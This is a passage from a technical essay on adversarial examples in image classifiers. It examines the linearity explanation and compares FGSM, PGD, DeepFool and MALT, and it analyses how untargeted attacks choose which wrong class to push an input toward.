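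This fits badly with the older idea that adversarial inputs sit in tiny pockets, since an attacker who moves far enough in the right direction doesn't have to hit a precise spot. But the plot is weaker evidence of linearity than it looks, because a maxout network is piecewise linear by construction and its logits must run in straight pieces along any line. Only the length of the pieces and the sharpness of the bends are informative. The plot also covers such a wide range of ε that small bends near the image would be hard to see, and it shows only one digit and one network.

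A linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data, so a nearly linear network should also be confident about inputs unlike its training data. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to their MNIST models and counted an error whenever any class received more than half the probability. The maxout network made errors on 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%, while the RBF network made none. But the softmax classifier with no hidden layers made errors on only 59.8%, so the deep network did worse than an exactly linear model.

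Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a rival explanation based on a similar observation. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a CIFAR-10 network assigned a chosen class more than 90% probability. The resulting images for each class varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, while photographs of a class varied along only 10 to 20. They conclude that each class's region fills so much of the input space that every image lies close to every class's region. They list local linearity as one of several proposed causes and call the origin of adversarial attacks mysterious.

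The two accounts are compatible. In a two-class linear model, the inputs above any confidence threshold are all the points on one side of a flat boundary, and that region has the full dimension of the input space. So the high dimension of such a region isn't enough to show whether a network is linear or curved.

### Networks with random weights

A mathematical version of the hypothesis exists for networks that nobody has trained yet. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of k units and a single output,

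f(x) = (1/√k) · (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x))

where ψ is the activation function, each aⱼ is +1 or −1 at random, and each weight vector wⱼ is random with a length of about 1. The sign of f gives the class. The input has d features and length √d, so a typical feature has size 1.

The proof rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

- the score f(x) has a typical size that doesn't grow with d or k;
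- the gradient's length doesn't shrink as d or k grows;
- the gradient hardly changes over distances much smaller than √d.

With ReLU units, the typical score and the gradient's length are both about 0.7, so a straight step of length about 1 along the gradient typically brings the score to zero. An input with 784 features has length 28, so the step is 3.6% of the input's length. With 150,528 features, it is 0.26%. The network may be complicated over distances comparable to √d, but the attacker never has to move the input that far. Bubeck and colleagues call the range in between "mesoscopic", and say their theorems can be thought of as a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis.

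The theorems cover smooth activation functions and ReLUs, with some limits on the number of units. In experiments, Bubeck and colleagues drew 100 random networks and 100 random inputs for each, and searched for the smallest step along the gradient that changed the sign of the output. With one hidden layer and both d and k above 50, they always found one, and its size stayed about constant as the networks grew. The same pattern held with up to six hidden layers, although deeper networks needed larger d and k before the attack always succeeded.

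*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any continuous activation function. Its proof also relies on a weaker form of linearity. Bubeck and colleagues showed that the network is nearly linear in every direction around the input, whereas Montanari and Wu showed this only along the gradient. Near-linearity along the gradient is harder to prove because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the network. They handled this dependence by observing that the gradient reveals only a small part of the weights and leaves the rest random. A one-step attack needs near-linearity only along one line, and the result doesn't establish how the decision boundary curves in other directions.

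Image classifiers are usually convolutional, and Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the single-step result to them. They assume random weights, a fixed number of layers, layers that don't widen too much, and a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU itself. The sketch of their proof gives a useful measure of how much bending an attack can survive. Suppose the score is at most a, the gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Then moving 2a/C along the gradient lowers the score by at least

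(2a/C) · (2C/3) = 4a/3

which is enough to change its sign. A gradient that shifts by a third of its length is still steady enough.

All of these theorems use a step along the gradient, not its sign. The difference probably matters little. Montanari and Wu show that the gradient's entries in a random two-layer network nearly follow a bell curve. For such a gradient, a sign step of the same Euclidean length gains about 80% as much as a gradient step.

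### From random weights to trained ones

Results about random weights may not hold after training, because training changes the weights to fit the data. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, raise this objection and prove a result about trained networks instead. They consider ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with a loss close to the usual one and steps so small that the weights follow a smooth path. The training examples have length √d, point in very different directions, and are few compared with d.

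For such data, a robust network exists, for example one that gives each training example its own hidden unit, which responds to no other example. Fooling this network requires a perturbation comparable in length to the input. But training that drives the loss to zero leads to a less robust network. If the number of examples is proportional to d and they are nearly at right angles to each other, a single perturbation of constant length, added or subtracted, changes the label of every example. It points from the sum of one class's examples to the sum of the other's. Vardi and colleagues attribute this to a known tendency of gradient training to find the smallest weights that separate the classes with a given margin, which in these networks does not keep the inputs far from the boundary.

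The theorem shows that training can produce fragile networks when robust ones are available. Vardi and colleagues construct the perturbation from the training data, so the theorem doesn't show that a single gradient step finds the weakness. It also covers only small networks and small datasets, although in their experiments the same perturbation fooled networks trained on many more examples than there were dimensions. Bubeck and colleagues mention that adversarial training can produce networks that resist one gradient step but not several. Finding out whether an ordinary deep classifier is linear enough for one step to fool it therefore requires measurement.

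### Counting the bends

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, showed how to count exactly the linear pieces of a network along a line between two inputs. Along this line, the input to each first-layer ReLU changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once, at a point that is easy to calculate. These crossing points cut the line into pieces. Within each piece the first layer is linear, so the same calculation works for the second layer, and so on to the output. This method finds every piece, whereas sampling points along the line can miss short ones.

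They applied this to lines that ran from a test image to its FGSM version, using only images whose label the attack had changed. They divided the number of pieces by the length of the line, and did the same for a random perturbation of equal size. If the original and adversarial images lay in the same linear region, the line between them would have a single piece. It had many, usually more in the FGSM direction than in the random one. On MNIST, the median ratio of FGSM to random was 1.36 for normally trained networks, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. The median was 1.22 for networks trained against PGD and 0.98 for networks trained with DiffAI, a method that aims for provable robustness.

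Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that this falsifies the fundamental assumption behind the linear explanation. It rules out the strict version, in which the image and its adversarial copy share one linear region. But the 2014 paper's explanation requires only that the gradient change little over the step. Counting linear pieces doesn't measure that change, because a slight bend counts as much as a sharp one.

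A random network's output can bend many times along a line while its gradient changes little. Take one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLUs, an input with 784 features, and a perturbation of length 1 in a direction fixed in advance and at right angles to the input. About 1.1% of the units switch on or off along the way, so the output bends more than 100 times. But each unit contributes so little that the gradient changes by only about 15% of its length. With a million units, the output would bend more than 11,000 times and the gradient would still change by about 15%.

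The extra bends in the FGSM direction may also have a harmless explanation. A unit switches when its weighted sum crosses zero. The FGSM step lines up with the weights that matter for the output, so it probably moves those sums further than a random step of the same size and makes more of them cross zero. A ratio of 1.36 is small compared with the difference in how much the two steps change the output.

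Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that the hypothesis does not require a single shared region, and ran a second test. They compared the gradient at the original image, which FGSM uses, with the gradient in each later piece of the line, and averaged the differences, weighted by the length of each piece. The average error over all images was more than 250%. If that figure is relative to the length of the original gradient, the gradients along the line must typically have been much longer than the original, since even a complete reversal at equal length gives an error of only 200%.

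This is the strongest evidence against the linear account, but it measures change in the whole gradient, while the attack depends on the slope along the step. A gradient can change enormously with little effect on that slope. Suppose an image has 784 pixels and every entry of its gradient is +0.05 or −0.05. The gradient's length is 1.4, and the slope along the sign direction is 784 × 0.05 = 39.2. If each entry then changes by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.125, the total change has a length of about 3.5, an error of 250% relative to the original gradient. But it typically alters the slope by only 3.5, or 9%. The changes in a real network are unlikely to be independent, so the true effect could be much larger. The reported figure is also an average, and a few images with tiny starting gradients could account for much of it.

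A more relevant test compares the actual change in a score along the step with the straight-line prediction. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) describes a version that raises ε from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 and measures nonlinearity as the gap between the two. *Semantic Router* (2025) reports a related test on large models that take both images and text. Their internal image features followed a linear approximation closely for small changes, but the error grew as the changes did. However, that test moved the input in the direction of an ordinary image rather than of an attack.

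Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attacks had fewer linear pieces in every direction they tested. The MALT study, which concerns the choice of target class, also found that robust models were nearly linear over the perturbation. Linearity therefore can't be the whole reason for a network's fragility, since a linear function is also easier to fool when its slope is steeper.

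### Shrinking the weights

Li and colleagues tried to test the hypothesis by making networks less linear and checking whether they became more robust. They trained small MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs, using different strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. They then attacked each network with FGSM at increasing ε. The accuracy curves crossed repeatedly, so no strength of weight decay was consistently better. The confidence curves stayed well apart. Li and colleagues concluded that linearity contributes to high confidence in wrong answers, but that the test doesn't show that it directly causes the errors.

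Weight decay is a poor way to vary linearity, though, because it makes the slopes smaller and does little to make the network more curved. In a two-class network, as in a linear model, halving the weights and bias of the output layer changes no label, with or without an attack, but it lowers confidence. For example, halving a margin of 4.9 cuts the probability from 99.3% to 92%. Differences in scale alone could therefore produce the pattern Li and colleagues found, even if all their networks were equally linear.

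### One step against many

Comparing FGSM with an iterative attack such as PGD gives a more practical test. If every entry of the loss gradient keeps the same sign throughout the box of allowed changes, each small step of PGD moves every feature in the same direction as FGSM does, until the feature reaches its limit. Both attacks then end at the same corner of the box. PGD can therefore beat a full FGSM step with the same ε only if some of the signs change inside the box, which means that the gradient changes direction.

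With three or more classes, the loss gradient can change direction even if the logits are perfectly linear. One wrong class may gain probability faster than the others during the attack, which gives it more weight in the loss gradient. A gap between the two attacks therefore shows that the loss gradient changed direction, but not that the logits are nonlinear. This problem doesn't arise with two classes.

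Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, report a two-class comparison using models that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacks could change six numerical features, such as age and hours worked per week. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) and *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) give figures for image classifiers, one a model for CIFAR-100 (a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) and the other a ResNet-50. The table shows accuracy. For the census models, this is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, and ε is in standard deviations of each feature.

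| Model | ε | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, census data | 0.3 | 76.45% | 64.12% | 64.12% |
| One hidden layer of 64 ReLUs, census data | 0.3 | 78.27% | 62.77% | 62.75% |
| CIFAR-100 classifier | 0.01 | – | 30.41% | 23.06% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 81.48% | 17.09% | 2.00% |

The two attacks agree on logistic regression, as they must because it is linear. They also agree almost perfectly on the small network, so its nonlinearity hardly matters to an attacker over this distance. That network has only one hidden layer and the attacks could use only six features, so the result is weak evidence about image classifiers.

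On the ResNet-50, one step removed about four-fifths of the accuracy and ten steps removed nearly all of it. Each of the ten steps was 0.01 long, so together they were just enough to carry a pixel from its original value to the edge of the box. PGD therefore did more damage because it changed direction between steps, not because it moved the pixels further. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) also shows a large gap in vision transformers, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Across 14 of them, accuracy ranged from 18.8% to 59.2% under FGSM and from 0.1% to 18.4% under PGD.

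Researchers have also measured how much the gradient turns. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) measures gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between gradients at different points in the box. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) tracks the cosine between gradients at successive PGD steps. In a network trained only on clean images, this cosine was moderate at the start and fell as the attack went on. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compares the perturbations that FGSM and seven-step PGD produce during adversarial training, and finds that the gap between the attacks widens at large ε.

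### How straight the path has to be

A network can be quite nonlinear along the step and still be fooled. Suppose the true class leads by a margin of 4, and the gradient at the input implies that the margin will fall by 2 for every 1/255 of ε. If the network were linear, the label would change at ε = 2/255. At ε = 8/255, the linear prediction is a fall of 16, four times what the attacker needs, so the label still changes as long as the average slope along the path is more than a quarter of the slope at the start. At ε = 2/255, even a slight loss of slope would keep the label from changing.

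Let ε₀ be the step size at which the margin would reach zero if it kept falling at its initial rate. A step of size ε succeeds if the margin's average rate of decrease over the step is more than ε₀/ε times the initial rate. Whether a network is linear enough therefore also depends on the image and the step size. An image with a small margin that initially falls steeply has a small ε₀, so one step works even if the network is far from linear.

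Raising ε lowers the required slope, but it also moves the input further from the only point where the attacker measured the gradient. Beyond some distance, the second effect can outweigh the first. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) reports accuracy and image distortion for a ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of 80.10%. Judging by the distortion figures, FGSM changed a typical pixel by about 19% of its range and PGD by only about 1.2%. Accuracy fell to 52.46% under FGSM and to 9.67% under PGD. FGSM's single step did much less damage with a perturbation about 16 times as large, so the gradient at the original image was a poor guide at that scale.

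In the random networks that Bubeck and colleagues analysed, the boundary lies about 1 unit from the input, while the network stays nearly linear over distances that grow almost as fast as √d. The gap between these distances is smaller in trained image classifiers. The ResNet-50 in the table was linear enough at ε = 0.1 for one step to fool it on roughly four-fifths of the images it had labelled correctly. For most of the rest, the box also contained an input that the network mislabelled, but the attacker had to recompute the gradient to find it.

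## Which class does the step push an input toward?

Basic FGSM has no chosen target, but the formula for the loss still favours some wrong labels over others. In a linear softmax classifier, a short calculation shows which. Each class j has a weight vector w_j and a constant b_j, and its logit is z_j = w_j·x + b_j. With C classes, the cross-entropy loss at the true class y is

L = −z_y + log(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_C))

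The gradient of z_j with respect to the input is simply w_j. The gradient of the logarithm is an average of all the weight vectors, in which each class counts in proportion to its probability p_j. Together they give

∇ₓL = p₁w₁ + … + p_C w_C − w_y

The probabilities add up to one, so w_y can be split into the same proportions and subtracted term by term. The true class's own term cancels, which leaves

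∇ₓL = the sum, over all wrong classes j, of p_j (w_j − w_y)

Moving along w_j − w_y raises class j's logit relative to the true class's. The gradient is therefore a sum of the directions toward all the wrong classes, each weighted by the probability the model gives that class. In a deep network, the gradient of z_j − z_y replaces w_j − w_y, and the formula is exact at the input where the attacker computes the gradient. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a similar breakdown into logit differences to study numerical errors in attacks.

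The cat photograph from the start, with probabilities of 26% for dog and 3.5% for truck, has the gradient

0.26 (w_dog − w_cat) + 0.035 (w_truck − w_cat)

The dog direction gets 7.4 times the weight of the truck direction, because the two logits differ by 2 and e² is 7.4. Each extra point of margin divides a class's weight by about 2.7. If the model were 99.99% sure of "cat", both weights would be tiny, but the sign step depends only on their proportions, not on the overall size of the gradient.

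FGSM adds the classes' terms before taking the sign. At each pixel, class j contributes its probability times that pixel's entry in w_j − w_y. An unlikely class can therefore determine the sign of the step at a pixel if its entry there is large enough.

With many classes, the step can be mainly a move away from the true class. Suppose an ImageNet classifier gives the true class 90% and the runner-up 4%, while the other 998 classes share the remaining 6%. The gradient then contains the true class's weight vector with a coefficient of −0.10, the runner-up's with 0.04, and each of the others with about 0.00006 on average. If the weight vectors are of equal length and at right angles to each other, a small step along this gradient lowers the true class's logit 2.5 times as fast as it raises the runner-up's. Lowering the true class's logit shrinks its margin over every other class by the same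 amount, which most helps the class with the smallest margin.

### "Untargeted adversaries are targeted"

Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, used a version of this formula to argue that untargeted attacks have predictable results. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with 20 steps of untargeted PGD. The classifier labelled almost half of the dogs as cats and over 40% of the cats as dogs, though their figure's caption gives "over 40%" for the dogs. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each would receive at most about 11% of a class's images.

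Hou and colleagues' explanation is that the attack favours "hard" classes. The last layer of a network multiplies an internal representation of the image by one weight vector per class. A wrong class is hard for an image if its weight vector makes a small angle with that representation. If all the weight vectors have the same length, the hardest class is the wrong class with the highest logit, the runner-up. Hou and colleagues found that the lengths were similar in a ResNet-18, between 1.08 and 1.13. So the formula predicts a bias toward the wrong classes that the network already scores highly. It doesn't explain why trained networks score "dog" highly for images of cats, and "cat" highly for images of dogs.

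The lemma in their paper also omits a term, (p_y − 1)w_y. It gives the gradient as the sum of p_j w_j over the wrong classes, passed back through the earlier layers. Their proof includes the missing term but sets it to zero because a perfect model would give the true class a probability of one. In that case every other probability would be zero too, and the whole gradient would vanish. At any other probability, the omitted coefficient equals in magnitude the sum of the coefficients they kept. For the cat photograph, the lemma keeps 0.26 w_dog + 0.035 w_truck and drops −0.295 w_cat.

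Rounding can make the lemma true in practice. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a computer rounds the true class's probability to exactly one when the other probabilities add up to less than about 0.00000003. If one other class accounts for nearly all of that sum, this happens when the margin exceeds about 17. The computer can still store the small probabilities accurately, so the computed gradient loses only its true-class term.

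Otherwise, restoring the term matters most for similar classes. If two classes have nearly parallel weight vectors, the difference between them is short. Two vectors of length 1.1 differ by 0.57 if the angle between them is 30 degrees, and by 1.56 if it is 90 degrees. A dog-like class may therefore have a high probability but a short difference vector, while a truck-like class has a low probability but a long difference vector. With these lengths and the probabilities in the cat photograph, the dog term is still 2.7 times as large as the truck term. Probabilities change exponentially with the logits, so they will often outweigh differences in length, but the lemma as printed doesn't show that the two can favor different classes.

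The counts for cats and dogs fit the corrected formula, but they are a weak test of it. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so the final label depends on much more than the blend at the clean image. The same counts would appear if the "cat" boundary were the closest one for most dogs, whatever the weights in the first gradient.

### How far away is each boundary?

For a linear classifier, the distance to each boundary follows from the same difference vectors. Let m_j be the margin against class j, and let S_j be the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w_j − w_y. As with the tolerance of a two-class linear model, the margin against class j can reach zero at

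ε = m_j / S_j

The closest-boundary class is the wrong class with the smallest ratio, and the runner-up is the wrong class with the smallest margin. They are the same class if S_j is the same for every wrong class, but may differ otherwise.

A class with almost the same weights as the true class tends to have a small margin, but it also has a small S_j, so the margin shrinks slowly as the input changes. Because both parts of the ratio tend to be small, its boundary may be the nearest or may be further away than that of a class very different from the true one.

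*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) describes the Euclidean version for linear support vector machines with several classes. This version divides each margin by the ordinary length of w_j − w_y, and the best attack aims at the class with the smallest result. In the paper's five example digits from MNIST, this attack turned a 7 into a 9, which looks similar, but it also turned a 4 into a 0 and a 1 into a 3.

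The nearest class can differ between the Euclidean norm and the max norm. Suppose two wrong classes both have a margin of 1. The first has a difference vector with 100 entries of 0.1, and the second has a single entry of 2 and zeros elsewhere. The Euclidean distances to their boundaries are 1 and 0.5, so the second class is closer. Under the max norm, the distances are 0.1 and 0.5, so the first class is closer. The max norm limits each feature separately, so all 100 features can change by 0.1 at once.

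In a deep network, the gradient of the margin replaces w_j − w_y, and the ratio becomes an estimate whose accuracy depends on how close to linear the network is near the input. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, use a similar quantity to find training images that should be easy to attack. They take the margin against the runner-up class and subtract ε times the sum of the absolute entries of its gradient. The result is negative exactly when the estimated distance to that boundary is less than ε. Because the score uses only the runner-up, it can miss an image whose nearest boundary is with another class.

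### A step toward the wrong boundary

An example with 100 features shows how FGSM can fail even if the logits are perfectly linear. Class A is the runner-up, with a margin of 1, and every entry of w_A − w_y is +0.1 or −0.1. Class B has a larger margin, and every entry of w_B − w_y is +0.4 or −0.4. The signs of the two difference vectors agree on 50 features and disagree on the other 50.

On features where the classes' entries have opposite signs, the step takes the sign of the class with the larger product of probability and entry size. Each class's probability is proportional to e^(−margin), which gives the last row of the table.

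| | Class A | Class B, margin 2 | Class B, margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute entries | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Distance to the boundary | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| Entry size × e^(−margin) | 0.037 | 0.054 | 0.020 |

If B's margin is 2, B's contribution is larger, so B determines the step's sign on every feature. B's margin falls by 40ε and reaches zero at ε = 0.05. A's margin doesn't change, because the step lowers it on the 50 features where the signs agree and raises it by the same amount on the other 50. The input therefore crosses its closest boundary, the one with B, although B isn't the runner-up.

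If B's margin is 3, B's boundary is still closer than A's, at 0.075 against 0.1, but B's probability has fallen so much that the step now pushes the input toward A. At ε = 0.08, the step reduces A's margin to 0.2 and leaves B's at 3, so the label stays correct. A step of the same size toward B would have reduced B's margin to −0.2 and changed the label. The cat photograph has the same margins, with dog trailing by 1 and truck by 3, so the closest boundary for a photograph with those scores could be truck's.

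The step doesn't reach the highest loss in the box, because the loss is curved even though the logits are linear. The loss rises from 0.35 to 0.63 when the step moves toward A, but it would rise to 0.95 if the step moved toward B. PGD recomputes the gradient after each small step, but this doesn't help when it starts from the clean input. Each step toward A raises A's probability and leaves B's margin unchanged, so PGD keeps moving toward A and ends at the same corner.

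In this example, B's boundary is the closer one when B's margin is below 4, but the FGSM step pushes the input toward B only when that margin is below 2.39. When the margin is between 2.39 and 4, the step pushes the input toward the more distant boundary.

These thresholds depend on how confident the model is. Halving all the logits doesn't move any decision boundary, but it cuts the margins in the failed case to 0.5 and 1.5, which brings the probabilities closer together. The step then pushes the input toward B and succeeds at ε = 0.08. Doubling the logits would favour the runner-up even more. So a more confident version of the same classifier can be harder to fool with FGSM without being any more robust.

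Another problem is that an attacker can maximise the cross-entropy loss perfectly and still fail to change the label. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares two sets of probabilities, which for ten classes could be as follows. In the first, the true class has 11%, one other class has 9% and the rest have 10% each, so the label is correct and the loss is 2.21. In the second, the true class has 49% and a single wrong class has 51%, so the label is wrong but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who could reach both would choose the first because its loss is higher, and would fail. Spreading probability over many wrong classes raises the loss but doesn't necessarily move the input across a decision boundary.

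### Attacking each class separately

The obvious remedy is to aim at every wrong class in turn and keep the one that is easiest to attack. Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) calls this the best case for a targeted attack and approximates it on ImageNet by trying 100 randomly chosen classes.

A targeted step suits this purpose because its gradient is much closer to a single class difference. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) derives this gradient for the last layer of a network. To raise the probability of a target class t, the input should move along the sum of p_i (w_t − w_i) over all the other classes. On a clean image, the true class y usually has most of the probability, so this direction is close to w_t − w_y, the best direction for crossing t's boundary. In the 100-feature example, a one-step attack aimed at B moves every feature in the direction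 that favors B and crosses the boundary at ε = 0.075.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, measured how often an ordinary attack misses a wrong label that it could reach. They generated random linear classifiers with three classes and ran PGD from two random starting points, using the highest wrong logit minus the true one as the loss. In a million repetitions, the attack succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs for which an adversarial example existed. When only one of the two wrong classes was reachable, it succeeded on 92.39%. The attack can fail if it starts where the unreachable class has the higher of the two wrong logits, because it then moves toward that class and gets stuck at the edge of the box.

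Gowal and colleagues proved that attacking each wrong class separately always finds the best perturbation if the logits are linear throughout the box. Their attack for deep networks, MultiTargeted, uses PGD to target each wrong class separately. Against two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, it lowered accuracy to 44.05% and 53.07%, compared with 44.51% and 53.70% for untargeted PGD with the same number of gradient computations. On an MNIST network, untargeted PGD did slightly better, lowering accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. They found that this network was far from linear near its data, so the random restarts mattered more than the choice of class.

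### DeepFool

Attacking every class is slow, and the boundary-distance formula offers a shortcut. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, use it to look for the smallest perturbation that changes a label. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Compute the margin against each wrong class and the gradient of that margin at the current input.
2. Divide each margin by the size of its gradient, which gives the distance to each boundary if the network were linear.
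3. Move just far enough to reach the closest of these estimated boundaries.
4. Stop if the label has changed; otherwise repeat from the new point.

At the end, DeepFool lengthens the perturbation by 2% to push the input over the boundary. For the max norm, "size" in the second step means the sum of the absolute entries, and the move in the third is a gradient sign step. Unlike the FGSM step, this move uses the gradient of a single margin and an ε only as large as appears necessary to bring that margin to zero. In the 100-feature example with B's margin at 3, DeepFool moves toward B and reaches its boundary in one move.

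On real networks, DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds. It can choose a different class in each round, since the estimates change as the input moves. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the algorithm is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. A boundary that looks closest from the starting point may bend away.

"DeepFool: a simple and accurate method to fool deep neural networks" compared DeepFool with FGSM on four networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, measuring the max norm of the perturbation relative to the brightest value in the image. FGSM needed a perturbation 1.9 to 3 times as large. On a convolutional MNIST network, it needed 0.26, compared with 0.10 for DeepFool. The choice of class accounts for only part of this gap. FGSM used a single ε, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, so many images were perturbed more than necessary.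 DeepFool adjusts its step to each image and can also correct its direction between rounds.

On some datasets, FGSM failed on a few images however large ε was. These failures must come from nonlinearity in the network or from clipping, because the blend of classes alone can't cause them. If the logits are linear, the cross-entropy loss is convex, so along any line it rises at least as fast as it did at the start. Without clipping, a large enough step must then change the label, even if it first heads for a boundary other than the nearest one.

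An FGSM step and a DeepFool perturbation can still push an input into the same class. In the opening example of the DeepFool paper, both attacks changed the label of a photograph from "whale" to "turtle", though FGSM's perturbation was larger.

### MALT

In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) tested whether the class with the closest boundary at the starting point is a better target than the wrong class with the highest logit. They compared against AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes as the de facto gold standard for testing robustness. AutoAttack's targeted attacks aim only at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, because attacking all 999 wrong classes on ImageNet would take too long.

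MALT also attacks nine classes, but it selects them from the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits. It divides each class's margin by the Euclidean length of the margin's gradient and keeps the nine classes with the smallest results. It then attacks them in turn with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, until one attack succeeds. DeepFool uses the same ratio to estimate the distance to each class, but MALT computes it only once, at the clean image, and then uses a stronger attack.

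The paper justifies this ranking with a lemma about linear classifiers, which says that the easiest class to reach is the one that minimises

⟨w_i − w_ℓ, x₀⟩ / ‖w_i − w_ℓ‖

Here ℓ is the class the model predicts for the input x₀, the angle brackets denote the dot product, and the double bars denote Euclidean length. As printed, the lemma has a sign error. Ignoring the constants b_i, which the ratio omits, the numerator is negative for every class other than ℓ, because ℓ has the highest logit. The smallest value would then belong to the most distant boundary. The lemma is correct if "smallest" refers to the absolute value and the numerator includes the constants. The lemma's perturbation also needs its sign reversed, or it would move the input away from the boundary. MALT's algorithm uses the full difference between logits, and its ranking makes sense if the values closest to zero come first.

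Melamed and colleagues divide by the gradient's Euclidean length, but all their attacks have a max-norm limit, for which the right divisor is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. The ranking is the same with either divisor if the entries of every class's gradient follow the same kind of distribution. If that distribution is bell-shaped, for example, the sum is about 0.8√n times the length for every class. The rankings differ only if some classes have gradients concentrated on a few pixels, as in the earlier example with a single entry of 2, and MALT would then rank those classes too highly.

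### Does the ranking survive the journey?

A target chosen at the clean image is useful only if it remains a good target along the path. Melamed and colleagues therefore measured how much the gradient changes along the path in two adversarially trained networks, one for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet. They moved each test image in 100 equal steps and divided the total change in the gradient by the gradient's original length.

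The drift stayed very small in random directions. Each of the 100 steps along the gradient's direction changed the gradient very little, but the changes accumulated, and the total varied widely between images. The average drift was nearly the same for the two datasets, although ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many features. They read this as support for the near-linearity that Bubeck and colleagues proved for random networks. However, the ImageNet path was only half as long per pixel, at 4/255 compared with 8/255.

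The path along the gradient was also much shorter than an FGSM step, because the gradient was scaled so that only its largest entry equalled ε. If the entries follow a bell curve, the path for an ImageNet image has only about a fifth of the Euclidean length of the sign step. The random path used the full ε on every feature. The gradient drifted more along its own path even though that path was shorter than the random one, and it would probably drift even more over a full FGSM step.

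They also compared the logits along the path from a clean image to an adversarial example with a straight-line prediction from the clean image. The two were close in the examples they show, but the logits were less straight for one of the images that AutoAttack had failed on. They suggest that such images are hard to attack because the network is less linear around them. If so, a ranking based on linearity is least reliable on the images where a better choice of target would help most.

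Their theory covers a simpler case, a network with one hidden layer trained on data that lie in a flat subspace of the input space. As in a linear model, the components of the weights perpendicular to that subspace keep their random starting values during training. The gradient barely changes along those directions over distances small compared with √d, where d is the number of input features. Melamed and colleagues infer from this that the ranking of target classes should stay the same along such a path. But their theorem is about a network with a single output, which has no classes to rank. It also requires an activation function whose slope is never close to zero, which excludes the ReLU.

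### Classes outside the top nine

MALT found adversarial examples for two ImageNet photographs on which AutoAttack had failed, by aiming at the classes with the 18th- and 52nd-highest logits. These classes are real counterparts of class B, since the network gave them low probabilities but their boundaries were within reach. An attack limited to the classes with the nine highest logits would not have targeted them.

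Such cases were rare. Across nine adversarially trained networks, four for CIFAR-100 and five for ImageNet, MALT fooled the network on every image that AutoAttack did and on a few more. Accuracy was 0 to 0.07 percentage points lower under MALT than under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-100 test set has 10,000 images and the ImageNet one had 5,000, so the difference is at most seven images per network. On CIFAR-100, Melamed and colleagues ran MALT five times and kept the best result, which could account for some of the gain there.

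MALT was also about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and about 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100, mostly because it leaves out the other parts of AutoAttack. At full length, MALT needs 1,900 forward or backward passes through the network, while AutoAttack needs 9,727. AutoAttack uses 5,000 of its passes on a search that doesn't use gradients and only 1,800 on its targeted APGD.

A more direct test of the ranking used the same APGD attack on an ImageNet network with both sets of nine targets. More of the successful attacks were on the first class in the list with MALT's order, so the estimated distance is a better guide to the easiest class than the logit alone. Extending the search from 100 candidates to all 1,000 classes left the accuracy at 59.84%, so including classes with very low logits made no difference.

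These results suggest that for most images either attack can turn into adversarial examples, at least one of the nine highest wrong logits belongs to a class that an allowed perturbation can reach. They don't show that the runner-up is usually the closest class, since both attacks make nine attempts. FGSM makes only one, so a poor choice of direction should lower its success rate more. All the networks were adversarially trained, and the gap could be different for ordinary ones.

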